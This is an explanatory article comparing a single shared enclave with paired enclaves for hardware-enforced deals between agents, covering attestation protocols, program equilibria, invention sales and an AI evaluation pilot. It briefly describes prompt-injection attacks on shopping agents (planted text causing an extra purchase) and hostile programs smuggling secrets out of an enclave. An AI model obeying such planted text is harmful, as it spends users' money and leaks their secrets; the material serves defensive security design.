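# One Shared Enclave or One on Each Side: Two Designs for Hardware-Enforced Agreements Between Agents

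## Enclaves, attestation and the two designs

An enclave is a program that runs in a sealed-off part of a computer, where the processor is designed to stop everyone else, including the machine's operator, from reading its memory or altering what it does. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The processor can sign a statement about which program is running there, which lets a remote party rely on a computation done on a machine it does not control. Cryptographers, game theorists and, more recently, people who build AI agents have looked at using enclaves to settle deals between parties that distrust each other. In one design, both parties send their instructions to a single enclave, which computes the outcome for both. In the other, each party runs its own enclave and acts on what the other's signature proves.

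Hardware is meant to solve a commitment problem, the inability to make a credible promise. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. A lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting yields more whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both defect and get 1. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that no amount of extra information or talk would help here, because the players already know everything about the game. A conditional commitment would help, because if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates, the other does best by cooperating too. Either agent would accept such a commitment if it could be sure the other was also bound, but a typed promise doesn't give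 that assurance.

The second running example is a sale. The seller will accept no less than 60 and the buyer will pay at most 100. They have agreed on a rule: if the buyer's limit is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, here 80, and otherwise they walk away. Each would gain 20. The trouble is that neither wants to name its number first, since a buyer who hears 60 will offer 61 and a seller who hears 100 will ask for 99. (The example takes the limits as honestly stated. A buyer who submitted 70 would pay 65, and no enclave prevents that.)

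### What an enclave proves, and what its host can still do

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six enclave platforms. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which makes it easier to move an existing AI agent inside but requires everyone to trust more code. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the memory of the graphics processor, which performs most of a large language model's computation.

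Whoever operates the machine is the *host*. When the host loads a program into an enclave, the processor computes a short hash of the program's initial code and data. This hash is the *measurement*, and it changes if any byte of that code or data changes. An *attestation* is a signed statement that a program with a given measurement runs in a genuine enclave, or produced a given output there. The signing key traces back to the chip maker or, for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, to Amazon.

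*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers what a verifier learns from an attestation when a public program takes some public and some secret input. The measurement identifies the program that ran. The verifier can tell that the public input and the output are genuine because the program writes a cryptographic commitment to them into the signed document, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code. A verifier who has the hash but no source code that compiles to it learns very little. An attestation also does not show that the program is any good, since a program with a bug in its pricing rule still gets a valid signature.

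Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, model attested execution with two operations. In their model, all genuine processors share one signing key pair, and anyone can obtain the public key.

- **install(prog)**: the host loads a program, and the processor returns a fresh random identifier, eid, for that particular copy.
- **resume(eid, inp)**: the host passes in an input. The processor runs the program on the input together with whatever memory the last call left behind, and returns an output *outp* with a signature σ = Sign(session, eid, prog, outp).

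Memory persists between calls, so a program can take the seller's number in one call and the buyer's in the next. The signature covers the output but not the input, so a carefully written program includes its inputs, or commitments to them, in its output. In the basic version of the model, which follows SGX, the signature is anonymous, so a verifier can tell that some genuine processor produced it but not which one.

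A remote agent still needs a way to get a secret past the host. Usually, the program generates a key pair and returns the public key as its first output. The agent checks the signature to confirm that the key came from the program it expected, then encrypts its secret under that key. The host carries the encrypted message but cannot decrypt it.

Even with sound hardware, though, the host carries every message. *POSE* (2022), a system for running contracts inside enclaves, assumes that nobody can break the enclave but that operators can still feed it wrong data, delay or drop its messages, disconnect it and switch the machine off. According to *Ekiden* (2018), another contract system, SGX's timer gives only a "no-earlier-than" reading, because the host can delay the message that carries it.

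*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) notes that SGX cannot limit how many enclaves with the same code a host launches on one machine, and that a host can give an enclave an old version of its saved state. Suppose the buyer in the sale hosts the enclave, and the program saves its state to disk after the seller's number goes in. The buyer submits 100, sees a price of 80 and works out that the seller's limit is 60. He then restarts the program from the saved state, submits 60 and buys at 60. A program for settling deals must be designed to prevent this, for example by never saving its state outside the enclave.

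All of this supposes that the hardware holds, and *Crossroads* (2026) cites recent work that extracted secrets from commercial enclaves or forged their attestations.

### Mediators and program equilibria

Game theorists have studied idealised versions of both designs without assuming any particular hardware. The counterpart of the shared enclave is the *mediator*, a reliable party that plays by a published rule for agents that choose to let it. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates Monderer and Tennenholtz's formal definition, in which a mediator consists of a set of messages that each agent may send it and one rule for every possible group of senders. Each rule turns the group's messages into a joint (possibly random) action for that group. An agent may choose to send no message and play for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable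 mediator cooperates for both agents if both commit to it and defects for an agent that commits alone. With the payoffs above, the game becomes the following, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Commit** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

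Committing never gives an agent a lower payoff than defecting, and it gives 3 instead of 1 when the other agent also commits. The mediator therefore produces cooperation even though using it is voluntary.

A *program equilibrium* can also support cooperation. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other's text, and the programs choose the actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to another program. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1. Because the program compares only text, one extra space in the other program triggers defection. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*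 (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls equilibria of this kind very brittle and studies programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text.

Tennenholtz accepts that the computer in his setting could be viewed as a mediator, but says the players interact differently because one player's program reasons about the other's. His programs run on one shared computer, so two programs that read each other could also run together in a shared enclave. With attestation, the programs don't need to share a computer, because comparing their measurements amounts to comparing their texts, and is just as brittle.

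Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish multilateral commitment devices, which need the consent of several parties, as a contract does, from unilateral ones, which an agent sets up alone. They think unilateral conditional commitments are usually much harder to construct, but a set of them can have the same effect as a joint agreement. Their example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which individual US states commit to giving their electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same commitment.

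In either case, something has to carry out the decision. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have authority to execute the actions they select. An enclave that outputs "pay 80" has settled the sale only if it also controls the money and the goods, for instance by holding the key that releases the payment.

### The shared enclave as a sequence of messages

Pass and colleagues give a protocol in which several parties without secure processors use one server's enclave. The version below has two agents and leaves out the additions that their security proof requires.

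1. The agents agree on the text of a joint program. For the sale, it takes two numbers and returns the midpoint or "no deal". The host installs it, and sends each agent the enclave's identifier and a public key that the program has generated for that agent, with an attestation.
2. Each agent checks the signature, checks that it covers the agreed program, encrypts its strategy under the key and sends it to the host, which passes it in.
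3. The enclave returns a signed list of the encrypted inputs it has received. Each agent looks for its own on the list. The agents also confirm to each other that they hold the same identifier, so that the host cannot have connected them to different copies.
4. Each agent sends an encrypted "ok". Once both have arrived, the enclave computes the outcome and encrypts it for each agent, and the host delivers it.

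Agents can submit much more than a number. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, model the sale of an invention, where the seller has to reveal the idea to show its worth and the buyer can then use it without paying. In their scheme, both sides delegate to AI agents inside one secure environment. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain. If both accept, the buyer receives the invention and the seller receives the money. If either exits, or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes the session. If either side refuses to delegate, the seller discloses nothing, as in the ordinary situation. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes the same arrangement to language models in its test scenarios, where the enclave erases the negotiation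 if there is no deal and releases the terms and the disclosed details together if there is one.

### Paired enclaves as a sequence of messages

When each side has its own enclave, both ends of the conversation need attestation. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) mentions this case for applications that need stronger assurance than one attested end can give. Such a pair of enclaves can be used in two quite different ways, and arguments that hold for one often don't hold for the other.

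In a *same-program pair*, both enclaves run one agreed joint program on both sides' inputs. Pass and colleagues also give a protocol for this.

1. Each agent installs the joint program on its own machine. The program returns one half of a key exchange, with an attestation, and the agents swap these.
2. Each agent checks that the other's signature covers the agreed program, and passes the other's half to its own enclave. The two enclaves now share a secret key that neither owner knows.
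3. Each agent gives its number to its own enclave, which returns it encrypted under the shared key. The agents swap the encrypted numbers.
4. Each enclave decrypts what the other side sent and runs the joint program. The seller reads 80 from her machine and the buyer reads 80 from his.

In an *own-program pair*, each enclave runs a program that its owner chose, and the program's actions depend on the other enclave's measurement or attested statements.

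1. Each agent installs its own program, whose text it may have published beforehand.
2. The enclaves exchange attestations. Each carries the program's measurement and a fresh public key, so that later messages under that key must come from the same enclave.
3. Each program verifies the other's attestation and applies its rule. The check has to happen inside the enclave, because the other side is relying on the program's reaction and not on its owner's.
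4. Each program takes its action, or releases a secret, or refuses.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each program can follow Tennenholtz's rule and cooperate if the other's measurement equals its own, and otherwise defect. A program cannot contain its own hash, because inserting the hash would change the hash, so it has to get its measurement from the processor. In the sale, the seller's program might release the number 60 only to a program whose published code computes the midpoint and then erases the number. Attested statements allow some privacy. The buyer could run a well-known program, load private instructions into it afterwards, and have it sign a statement that his limit is at least 70. The measurement covers only the initial code and data, so it does not include the instructions, and the statement is as reliable as the well-known program.

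The own-program pair is the less developed design. Forough and colleagues sketch agents in separate enclaves, where one side uses the other's measured code to decide whether to hand over secrets or accept results. They present this as a concept and find no established framework that combines the pieces. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites work by Tian and colleagues on letting agents from different organisations verify each other's enclaves without exposing operational data to each other or to a central verifier. That work would supply the second step above, but not the rule a program should apply in the third.

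A same-program pair computes exactly what a shared enclave would compute, so the choice between them depends on where the program runs and who sees the result first. With an own-program pair, the agents don't need to agree on a joint program, but each must reveal enough about its code for the other to trust it. This affects which agreements the agents can reach and how much of its strategy each gives away. A shared enclave needs a host both agents accept, and that host might side with one of them. In a pair, each agent has physical possession of a machine that holds the other's secrets. In the same-program pair, the seller can take the buyer's encrypted number, read the price from her own enclave and quit without sending her own number. In the shared design, if the buyer's message fails to arrive, the enclave cannot determine whether the buyer or the host is to blame.

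## The case for one shared enclave

A shared enclave is appealing because it comes close to a trusted third party who hears both sides, announces the result and forgets the rest. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with the Millionaires' Problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them launches an enclave with open-source software that takes both balances, outputs the richer person's name, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the software's signed hash before sending their balances.

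A shared enclave gives the two sides only one program to audit. In an own-program pair, each side has to understand the other's program and work out how the two programs will interact. A shared enclave also produces one outcome from one run, while a same-program pair runs the joint program twice and the runs have to agree. The runs will always agree if the program just computes the midpoint of two numbers. But if it contains language models, which pick their words partly at random, the two runs will produce different negotiations unless the enclaves share their random numbers and their processors round identically, or one enclave computes for both.

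The agents don't need to own special hardware. Pass and colleagues give the example of several hospitals that want to analyse their combined medical records. None owns a secure processor, but they can rent a cloud server that has one. Cryptographic protocols can do the same job without an enclave, but the existing ones require cryptographic work that grows at least in proportion to the program's running time. With an enclave, the number of cryptographic operations stays the same however long the program runs, which matters a great deal when the program is a conversation between two language models.

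A shared enclave also holds both strategies in one place. Some programs, like those that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study, decide by running their opponent's program, so they need a copy of it. The enclave can give them one without either owner seeing the other's code.

### What each step of the protocol prevents

Each check in the single-server protocol from Pass and colleagues, outlined earlier, blocks a particular trick by the host. In the sale, suppose the host wants to learn the seller's limit, which is 60.

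1. The attestation covers each agent's public key as well as the program. Without it, the host could hand over a key of its own and read whatever the agent encrypted under it.
2. Each agent picks a fresh random key, k, and encrypts its strategy together with k under the public key. From then on, the agent and the enclave share a secret that the host doesn't know.
3. Each agent looks for its own message on the enclave's signed list of inputs. Anyone can encrypt under a public key, so the host could otherwise throw away the buyer's message and submit a limit of 65 in his name. The program accepts inputs only once, which stops the host from feeding the same copy a second set to see how the price moves.
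4. The agents compare identifiers because the host could otherwise run two copies, with the seller's real number and an invented buyer in one, and the buyer's real number and an invented seller in the other. Each agent would still find its own message on the list. This check works only if the agents can talk over a channel that the host cannot tamper with, which the protocol assumes.
5. The enclave waits for every agent's "ok", encrypted under k. Suppose it computed as soon as the numbers arrived. With two copies running, the host could enter an invented buyer's limit of 100 beside the seller's 60, read the price of 80 with the invented buyer's key, and work out the 60. The seller would discover the mismatched identifiers too late.
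6. The enclave encrypts the result for each agent under that agent's k. Nobody else knows k, so a result that decrypts correctly needs no further signature. The agent rejects any encrypted message that it has seen before, because the host could otherwise send the agent's own "ok" back to it in place of the result.

Nothing here forces the host to deliver the result to both agents, a problem that Pass, Shi and Tramèr treat separately under fairness.

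### The deniability objection

The main theoretical objection to the design comes from the same paper. Its Theorem 2 states that if even one party lacks a secure processor, the parties cannot achieve universally composable multi-party computation without additional setup. This weakens the case for the shared enclave, because one of its attractions was that the agents would not need secure processors of their own.

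Universal composability is a demanding standard for proving that a protocol is secure. Cryptographers compare the real protocol with an imaginary one in which an incorruptible party collects the inputs and hands out the results. The real protocol passes if an algorithm, the *simulator*, can reproduce everything an attacker sees in it using only what the imaginary one reveals. This must hold even when any number of other protocols run at the same time. Anyone who builds on a protocol that passes can treat it as the incorruptible party and ignore the details.

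Every enclave deal relies on the same chip maker's key, so an attestation from one deal can serve as evidence outside it. Suppose two companies explore a merger through an enclave on the first company's server, and the second company has no secure processor. The second company can show the attestation to a journalist. If attestations are anonymous, the signature doesn't identify the server's owner, but the journalist still learns that somebody with a genuine processor ran the merger program, because the second company could not have made the signature itself. With an incorruptible go-between instead of an enclave, the journalist would have only the second company's word. If the second company did own a secure processor, the attestation would prove nothing, since the company might have produced it itself. Conference slides by Pass and colleagues give this loss of deniability as the concrete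 security problem.

The proof covers every possible protocol. The simulator must recover the input of a dishonest agent that has no processor, using only that agent's messages. The honest party receives the same messages and can also query its own processor, which the simulator cannot do. So if the simulator could recover the input, the honest party could too, and the input would not be secret. This problem does not arise when the dishonest agent has a processor, because the protocol can then require the agent to give its input to that processor, where the simulator can read it.

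Even given Theorem 2, the six steps still hide the seller's number. In many deals, the parties would welcome an attestation that outlasts the deal as a receipt. The objection matters most when the existence of the talks is secret. A more general drawback is that a protocol that fails the standard needs a new security argument for each setting in which it runs alongside other protocols.

Pass and colleagues repair the design in Theorem 4 by adding a trusted third party, which could be the chip maker. The third party publishes a reference string and keeps a master key. Any agent may ask it for an *identity key*, which is a signature on that agent's name, but honest agents never ask. The enclave program includes two backdoors. Anyone who presents an agent's identity key can obtain the secret key that protects that agent's input and choose the result that the agent receives. The backdoors give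 the simulator the powers it lacked. They don't endanger honest agents, because nobody obtains an honest agent's identity key.

The repair also has the host send each agent an encrypted object and a proof that the object contains either a valid attestation or that agent's identity key. The agent knows it never asked for an identity key, so it can conclude that the attestation is real. An outsider can't conclude this, because the agent might have requested the key and built the proof itself.

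The cryptographic work still doesn't grow with the length of the program, so the main drawback is that the agents must trust whoever holds the master key. That party could compute any agent's identity key and, with the host's help, read that agent's strategy. If the chip maker holds the master key, the agents don't have to trust anyone new, since they already rely on the chip maker not to forge attestations. But the single program that both sides must audit now contains backdoors, and both must confirm that only the right key opens them. The enclave can't avoid the need for a third party by generating the string itself, because its attestation that it did so would again be evidence that somebody took part.

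Paired enclaves still have the problem on some hardware. The two-processor protocol from the same paper relies on anonymous attestations, and it fails the standard if the signature identifies the machine. According to Trask and colleagues, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP derive a separate key for each chip, and the manufacturer certifies each one. The repaired single-server protocol adapts easily to signatures that identify the machine.

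### Selling an invention through one enclave

*NDAI Agreements*, by Stephenson and colleagues, is the fullest economic account of what two agents gain from a shared enclave. It addresses what economists call the *hold-up problem*, in which a buyer who has seen an inventor's idea can use it without paying. In the model, the invention is worth v, between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows v. If she develops it alone, she gets a fraction a of that value, while a buyer could realise all of it. If she shows him a part worth d, he ends up with d − P if he pays a price P, and with d if he takes it without paying. Taking is always better for him, so she shows him nothing. With v = 0.8 and a = 0.4, she gets 0.32 alone, he gets nothing, and the remaining 0.48 is lost.

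The enclave combines the two sides' AI agents into a single function. This function takes both private inputs and some random noise, and returns only the results of the agents' final actions. The seller's agent can therefore show the buyer's agent the whole invention.

The agents divide the value by Nash bargaining, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have with no deal. If the seller receives s and the buyer receives v − s, the rule maximises

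(s − av) × (v − s).

The product is largest when the two gains are equal, which gives a price of

s = av + (v − av)/2 = (1 + a)v/2.

The seller's share of the value is therefore (1 + a)/2. In the example it is 0.7, so the price is 0.56. The seller gains 0.24 over the 0.32 she would have made alone, and the buyer also gains 0.24. Full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium if the agents are perfect and the invention is not so valuable that the enclaves' operators would collude to steal it.

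The formula assumes that a is known. The buyer's agent can inspect the invention and judge v, but nothing inside the enclave reveals what the seller would earn alone. If she could convince the agent that a was 0.8 when it was actually lower, the price would rise to 0.72.

Stephenson, Miller and their co-authors also explain why they prefer an enclave to zero-knowledge proofs, which let a seller prove chosen facts about a secret without revealing anything else. A buyer who wants a forklift might ask for proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds on little petrol, pay, and receive an elephant because he didn't know which questions to ask. Proving even one fact can also give too much away, since rivals may benefit from learning that something is possible. Inside the enclave, the buyer's agent sees the whole product and can choose its questions accordingly.

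The buyer could try to pressure the seller into a low price by limiting his agent's budget. If the agent has only 0.35 to spend, the seller in the example still does better by accepting than by walking away with 0.32. But the buyer would lose every seller who could make more than 0.35 alone. A seller could also respond by handing over only part of the invention. Another remedy is to require both sides to inspect the budget beforehand.

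#### When the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues then let the agents make mistakes. The seller's agent can err only by disclosing too little, which shrinks the deal but leaves the seller no worse off than if she had stayed out. The buyer's agent offers the right price plus a random error, equally likely to be anything between −E and E. To limit the damage, the seller's agent rejects any offer below the right price, and the budget stops the buyer's agent from paying more than the price of the best possible invention.

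When the seller's share is 0.6, the buyer expects to lose money once E exceeds 0.4 without a budget cap, or 0.6 with one. Both are large errors, given that the average invention in the model is worth 0.5. The cap's advantage shrinks quickly as the seller's share rises. At the share of 0.7 in the example above, the thresholds are 0.30 without a cap and about 0.36 with one. The cap limits the loss on any one sale, but the agent can still pay the top price for a poor invention.

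The acceptance threshold also blocks worthwhile sales. The seller's agent turns down 0.55 for an invention priced at 0.56, although its owner would make only 0.32 alone. Since half of all errors are negative, half of all sales fail, however small the errors are. In this version of the model, the two safeguards preserve half of the gains from trade, although the paper's abstract concludes that they preserve most. The better-supported result is that both owners still gain by entering the enclave, as long as the errors are moderate.

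The buyer could tell his agent to offer slightly more than the right price. In the paper's worked case, where errors reach twice the seller's share, he gains from this only if her share is below one half. Her share is (1 + a)/2, which is never below one half, so he would lose more on the sales that were going through anyway than he would gain on the ones he rescued. When errors are small, he gains by offering more, because a slight increase saves many sales at little cost.

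The model assumes that all these errors are random and average out to zero. It also assumes that the agents disclose freely once an enclave protects them, but experiments would have to show whether language models do. And it doesn't account for an agent that deliberately causes the other's mistakes, for instance by hiding instructions to a language model in the description of the invention.

### Running two hostile programs in one enclave

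When each side submits only a number, the inputs pose little risk to the joint program. A submitted program is more dangerous. The buyer's program could search the enclave's memory for the seller's invention, send it out over the network, or hide it in the final answer. It could also run forever, so that nobody gets a result.

The joint program therefore needs a supervisor that both sides have audited. The supervisor gives each submitted program its own area of memory and no direct access to the network or the disk. It relays all messages between the programs. It also restricts each program's final output, for example to a price or the word "exit", because free text could contain a description of the invention.

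The supervisor also needs to limit computation. It can stop a program that exceeds its allowance and treat this as an exit. The allowance should be a number of steps or of calls to a language model, because the host can interfere with how the enclave measures time. If the programs may run each other, the supervisor has to limit those runs too. For example, a buyer's program that can test the seller's program on trial offers could start at 90, lower the offer until the seller's program refuses, and then offer 60, the lowest price accepted. The number of trial runs each side gets is part of the terms of the deal, and the agents need to settle it before they submit anything.

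*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that puts many AI agents that don't trust each other into one protected virtual machine. Omega uses AMD SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100. A small monitor runs at the highest of three privilege levels, the code that launches agents and enforces the rules runs below it, and the agents run at the lowest level in separate sandboxes. An agent has no direct network access, so every message to a tool or another agent passes through a policy engine that the agent cannot inspect or change.

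A policy can restrict which tools and agents an agent may contact, what values it may send and how many times it may call a function. In one test attack, a user asks for a guitar, but text planted in the agent's context says that guitars always come in pairs. A rule that allows one purchase blocks the second. Bodea and colleagues tried five types of attack, each with 20 user requests, on an agent that runs OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. Without policies, the attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. With policies, none succeeded, though for one type the defence was to ask the user for permission.

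The researchers wrote these policies to counter attacks they already knew about, so the result is better evidence about the enforcement than about whether an owner would write the right rule. The agents also remained easy to distract. They made the correct tool call for 99% of requests under normal conditions, 71% when the context contained malicious text, and 81% when it contained such text and the policies were active. In a negotiation, a policy could enforce the buyer's budget, but it wouldn't stop the seller's agent from talking the buyer's agent into spending all of it.

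Putting the agents together saves memory and time. Compared with one protected virtual machine per agent, Omega used about a tenth of the memory and delivered messages between two agents three to seven times faster. However, the prototype the researchers measured did not yet have the hardware privilege levels, whose overhead they estimated separately. They also exclude two obvious attacks for a hostile program that shares a machine with its opponent: denial of service and side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from timing or memory use.

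Omega's main example is an application in which two agents work for the same company, with components from several suppliers. The application's developer writes the supervisor program that launches the agents and controls which of them may talk to each other, so Omega is not a neutral mediator as it stands. Two opposed owners could use it if both inspected that program and the policies before submitting anything. Omega's attestation helps with this because it covers the policies and models as well as the agents' code.

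### A shared enclave between two organisations

In the pilot by Trask and colleagues, Google and the outside evaluators each had secrets to protect. Google wanted to keep the weights and code of its language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite private. The evaluators had safety tests that lose their value if the questions leak into a model's training data. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied questions that no model had ever processed, from a reserve set held by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. An earlier trial in 2024, with the UK's institute and the AI company Anthropic, had used the much older GPT-2 and five rows of data.

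Either party can launch the enclave, and the only privilege the launcher gains is the ability to switch it off. Both parties check the attestation, upload their code and data, and then review each other's submissions. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved. The parties also agree in advance who receives the result.

Both sides may want to hide part of their code, which makes the review harder. Under the proposed solution, a party may black out sections of its code if the enclave confirms that those sections call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This is possible because even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The other party can then approve code that it hasn't fully read. However, the check doesn't restrict what the permitted outputs contain, so hidden code could still encode a test question in the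 digits of a score. It therefore matters who receives the score, which in this design is the evaluator.

The rule that nothing runs without both approvals suits a mediator, but the pilot's host was hardly neutral. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave's guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the hardware maker have too little incentive to collude against the user. In the pilot, Google owned the model under test, operated the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators relied partly on Google's word about its own machine. Some of the model's code also used proprietary functions that were neither open to inspection nor on the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. The enclave also did not have to settle a negotiation, since the parties had fixed the computation beforehand and only the score was unknown.

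According to the same team, the main obstacle to such evaluations is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than the computing overhead, which they put below 5%. Auditing one program takes less work than auditing two, but the audit is still most of the work when that program contains both sides' secret code.

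## The case for an enclave on each side

The outside evaluators in Google's pilot had to send their secret questions to Google's own cloud. When each side brings its own enclave, neither has to accept the other's host or find a neutral one. Tian, She and Li (2024), in *SRAS*, explain why it can be hard to find a neutral party to verify the enclaves of several companies computing together in a cloud. A participant acting as verifier has a stake in the result. An outsider might secretly work with one participant, and if its service fails, nobody can verify anything. The verifier also learns which machine and program each company uses, which would help an attacker get hostile software onto the same machine. They therefore give each company its own verifier.

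Each agent also hosts its own enclave, so the buyer can restart or switch off his own machine but not the seller's. The seller can leave her enclave running and deal with one buyer after another, whereas a shared enclave needs a host that each new buyer accepts.

In an own-program pair, the seller may be able to keep the private instructions that set her strategy in her own enclave and send out only offers and attestations.

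Some own-program pairs would work even if the enclaves leaked their memory. If both programs are public and hold no secrets, as with Tennenholtz's, someone who reads an enclave's memory learns nothing new. The agents need the hardware only to run the right program and sign each message truthfully. Pass and colleagues prove that two parties who both own processors can commit to hidden values even if every enclave leaks its whole memory to its host and only the attestation key stays secret. In the sale, the seller would give the number 60 to her enclave, which could later sign a statement that this was her number. The leak would do no harm before then, because only she could read it. She could no longer change her number, and the buyer could name his limit without having seen hers. But he would learn the 60 once she opened the commitment, even if there were no deal, so a commitment doesn't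 replace a program that computes the midpoint in secret.

### One mediator run twice

The same-program pair has the strongest theoretical support. In Theorem 3, Pass and colleagues prove that two parties who each have a secure processor can compute any function of their inputs under the universal-composability standard, provided that secure key exchange exists. The number of cryptographic operations stays fixed however long the function takes to run, and no third party holds a master key. The theorem doesn't guarantee that both parties receive the result.

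The joint program has three entry points, "keyex", "send" and "compute", which an owner can call once each, in that order. For the sale, the full version of the protocol outlined earlier runs as follows.

1. **Install.** Each agent installs the program on its own machine. The program text contains the pricing rule, the names of both parties and a marker for the side on which this copy runs.
2. **Exchange keys.** The seller's enclave picks a secret random number x and returns gˣ, where g is a public constant and nobody can feasibly work out x from gˣ. The buyer's enclave picks y and returns gʸ. Each processor signs its value together with the program text and the enclave's identifier, and the agents swap the signed values.
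3. **Check.** Each agent verifies that the signature comes from a genuine processor and covers the other side's copy of the agreed program.
4. **Encrypt.** Each agent gives its own enclave the other side's value and its own number. The seller's enclave computes (gʸ)ˣ and the buyer's computes (gˣ)ʸ. These are equal, so the enclaves now share a key. Each encrypts its owner's number under that key, in a form that reveals any tampering, and the agents swap the ciphertexts.
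5. **Compute.** Each enclave decrypts the other side's number and applies the pricing rule to 60 and 100. Each agent reads 80 from its own machine.

The agents can do the checking in step 3 outside their enclaves, because an agent who skips it endangers only itself. If the buyer gives his enclave a made-up value instead of the seller's, his enclave derives the wrong key and can't decrypt her number.

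As in the single-server protocol, the limit on calls stops the buyer from trying one number after another to see how the price moves. Starting a second copy of the program doesn't help him, because that copy picks a new y and can't decrypt anything the seller's enclave encrypted for the first one. The "compute" step also rejects any ciphertext that its own enclave produced, because both sides use one key and the buyer could otherwise pass off his own number as the seller's.

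One feature of the program exists only for the security proof. In the "compute" step, an owner may supply a value v, which the enclave signs and returns instead of the true result. The simulator uses v to get the correct result signed, because it has to imitate an honest party without knowing that party's number. An honest agent always leaves v empty, and a dishonest one that fills it in just gets its own value back and deceives no one else.

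However, this makes the signed result useless as a receipt. The buyer could have his enclave sign a price of 10 and take the result to a bank, but a bank that had read the program would ignore it. If the agents want an attestation to trigger the payment, they need a different program, which the proof of Theorem 3 won't cover.

The protocol is in effect one mediator run twice. Both copies apply the same pricing rule, which the agents must agree on beforehand, as with a shared enclave. Each agent's input also leaves its own machine. The seller's number is decrypted inside the buyer's machine, so its secrecy depends on how well the processor there is protected against tampering by the buyer.

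### Signatures that identify the machine

The proof of Theorem 3 also requires anonymous attestations. The simulator has to produce an honest seller's messages, including an attestation from her enclave, using only the dishonest buyer's processor. If attestations are anonymous, his processor can produce one that looks exactly like hers. If the signature identifies her processor, his cannot produce it, and he can use the attestation to prove to a journalist that she took part.

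Intel has offered both kinds of signature. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes an older scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, whose signatures are anonymous. In December 2018, Intel introduced a second scheme, which Tian and colleagues describe as the latest for SGX. Each machine has its own key, and Intel publishes a certificate for it. An attestation key signs the enclave's statement, and the machine's key certifies the attestation key. Anyone who has the certificates can follow the chain from the statement back to Intel and check whether Intel has revoked any of the keys.

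The chip-specific keys of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP also identify the machine, so Theorem 3 doesn't cover the protocol when the attestations use any of these keys.

The practical damage may be modest. The attack Pass and colleagues describe proves that the seller took part but doesn't reveal her number. If she rents her machine from a cloud company, the signature identifies a chip in a data centre, and the journalist would still have to find out who was renting it. Anonymous attestations don't fully protect her anyway. If her messages carry proof of who sent them, the buyer could receive them inside another enclave and have it attest to everything she wrote. And in some deals, identification is welcome because it lets the buyer confirm he is dealing with the same machine as last time.

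Agents who need deniability could probably use the method from the repaired single-server protocol, in which the host proves that it holds a valid attestation without showing it. But this would require a third party with a master key, which would remove one of the main attractions of having an enclave on each side.

### Two programs that check each other

In an own-program pair, each program reads the other's measurement and uses it to choose an action. This is easy for Tennenholtz's rule, because both programs are the same and each only has to compare the other's measurement with its own.

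Suppose the seller and the buyer use different programs, and each wants their own program to cooperate only with the other's. The seller pastes the hash of the buyer's program into hers, which changes her program's hash. The buyer then pastes her new hash into his program, which changes his program's hash, so the hash in her program is now out of date. Chen and Zhang compare this to a deadlock, in which each side waits for the other to finish. Trial and error won't solve the problem, because no one knows a practical way to find two programs that contain each other's hashes.

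The ways around this all require trusting someone else. SGX also records who signed a program, so the seller's program could accept any program signed by a named developer. But it would then also accept an old version with a known security hole, and in a negotiation, the developer may be the opponent. A trusted server could instead verify both enclaves and introduce them to each other, or auditors could approve programs in advance, with the auditors' public keys built into both sides' code, as in the open-source platform Apache Teaclave. These last two options bring back the neutral party the agents were trying to avoid.

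Chen and Zhang's system, MAGE, needs no such party. It exploits the way the processor computes a measurement. The processor goes through the program in small blocks and updates a running value after each one. Anyone who has the running value at some point, and everything after that point, can finish the calculation without the earlier part.

1. The seller writes her program and leaves an empty segment at the end. Call the running value just before that segment s. The buyer does the same, and his running value is b.
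2. The owners exchange programs, inspect them and compute s and b.
3. Both fill the empty segment with the same content, A, which consists of s and b.
4. The seller's measurement is now finish(s, A), where "finish" means continuing the hash from s through A. The buyer's is finish(b, A).
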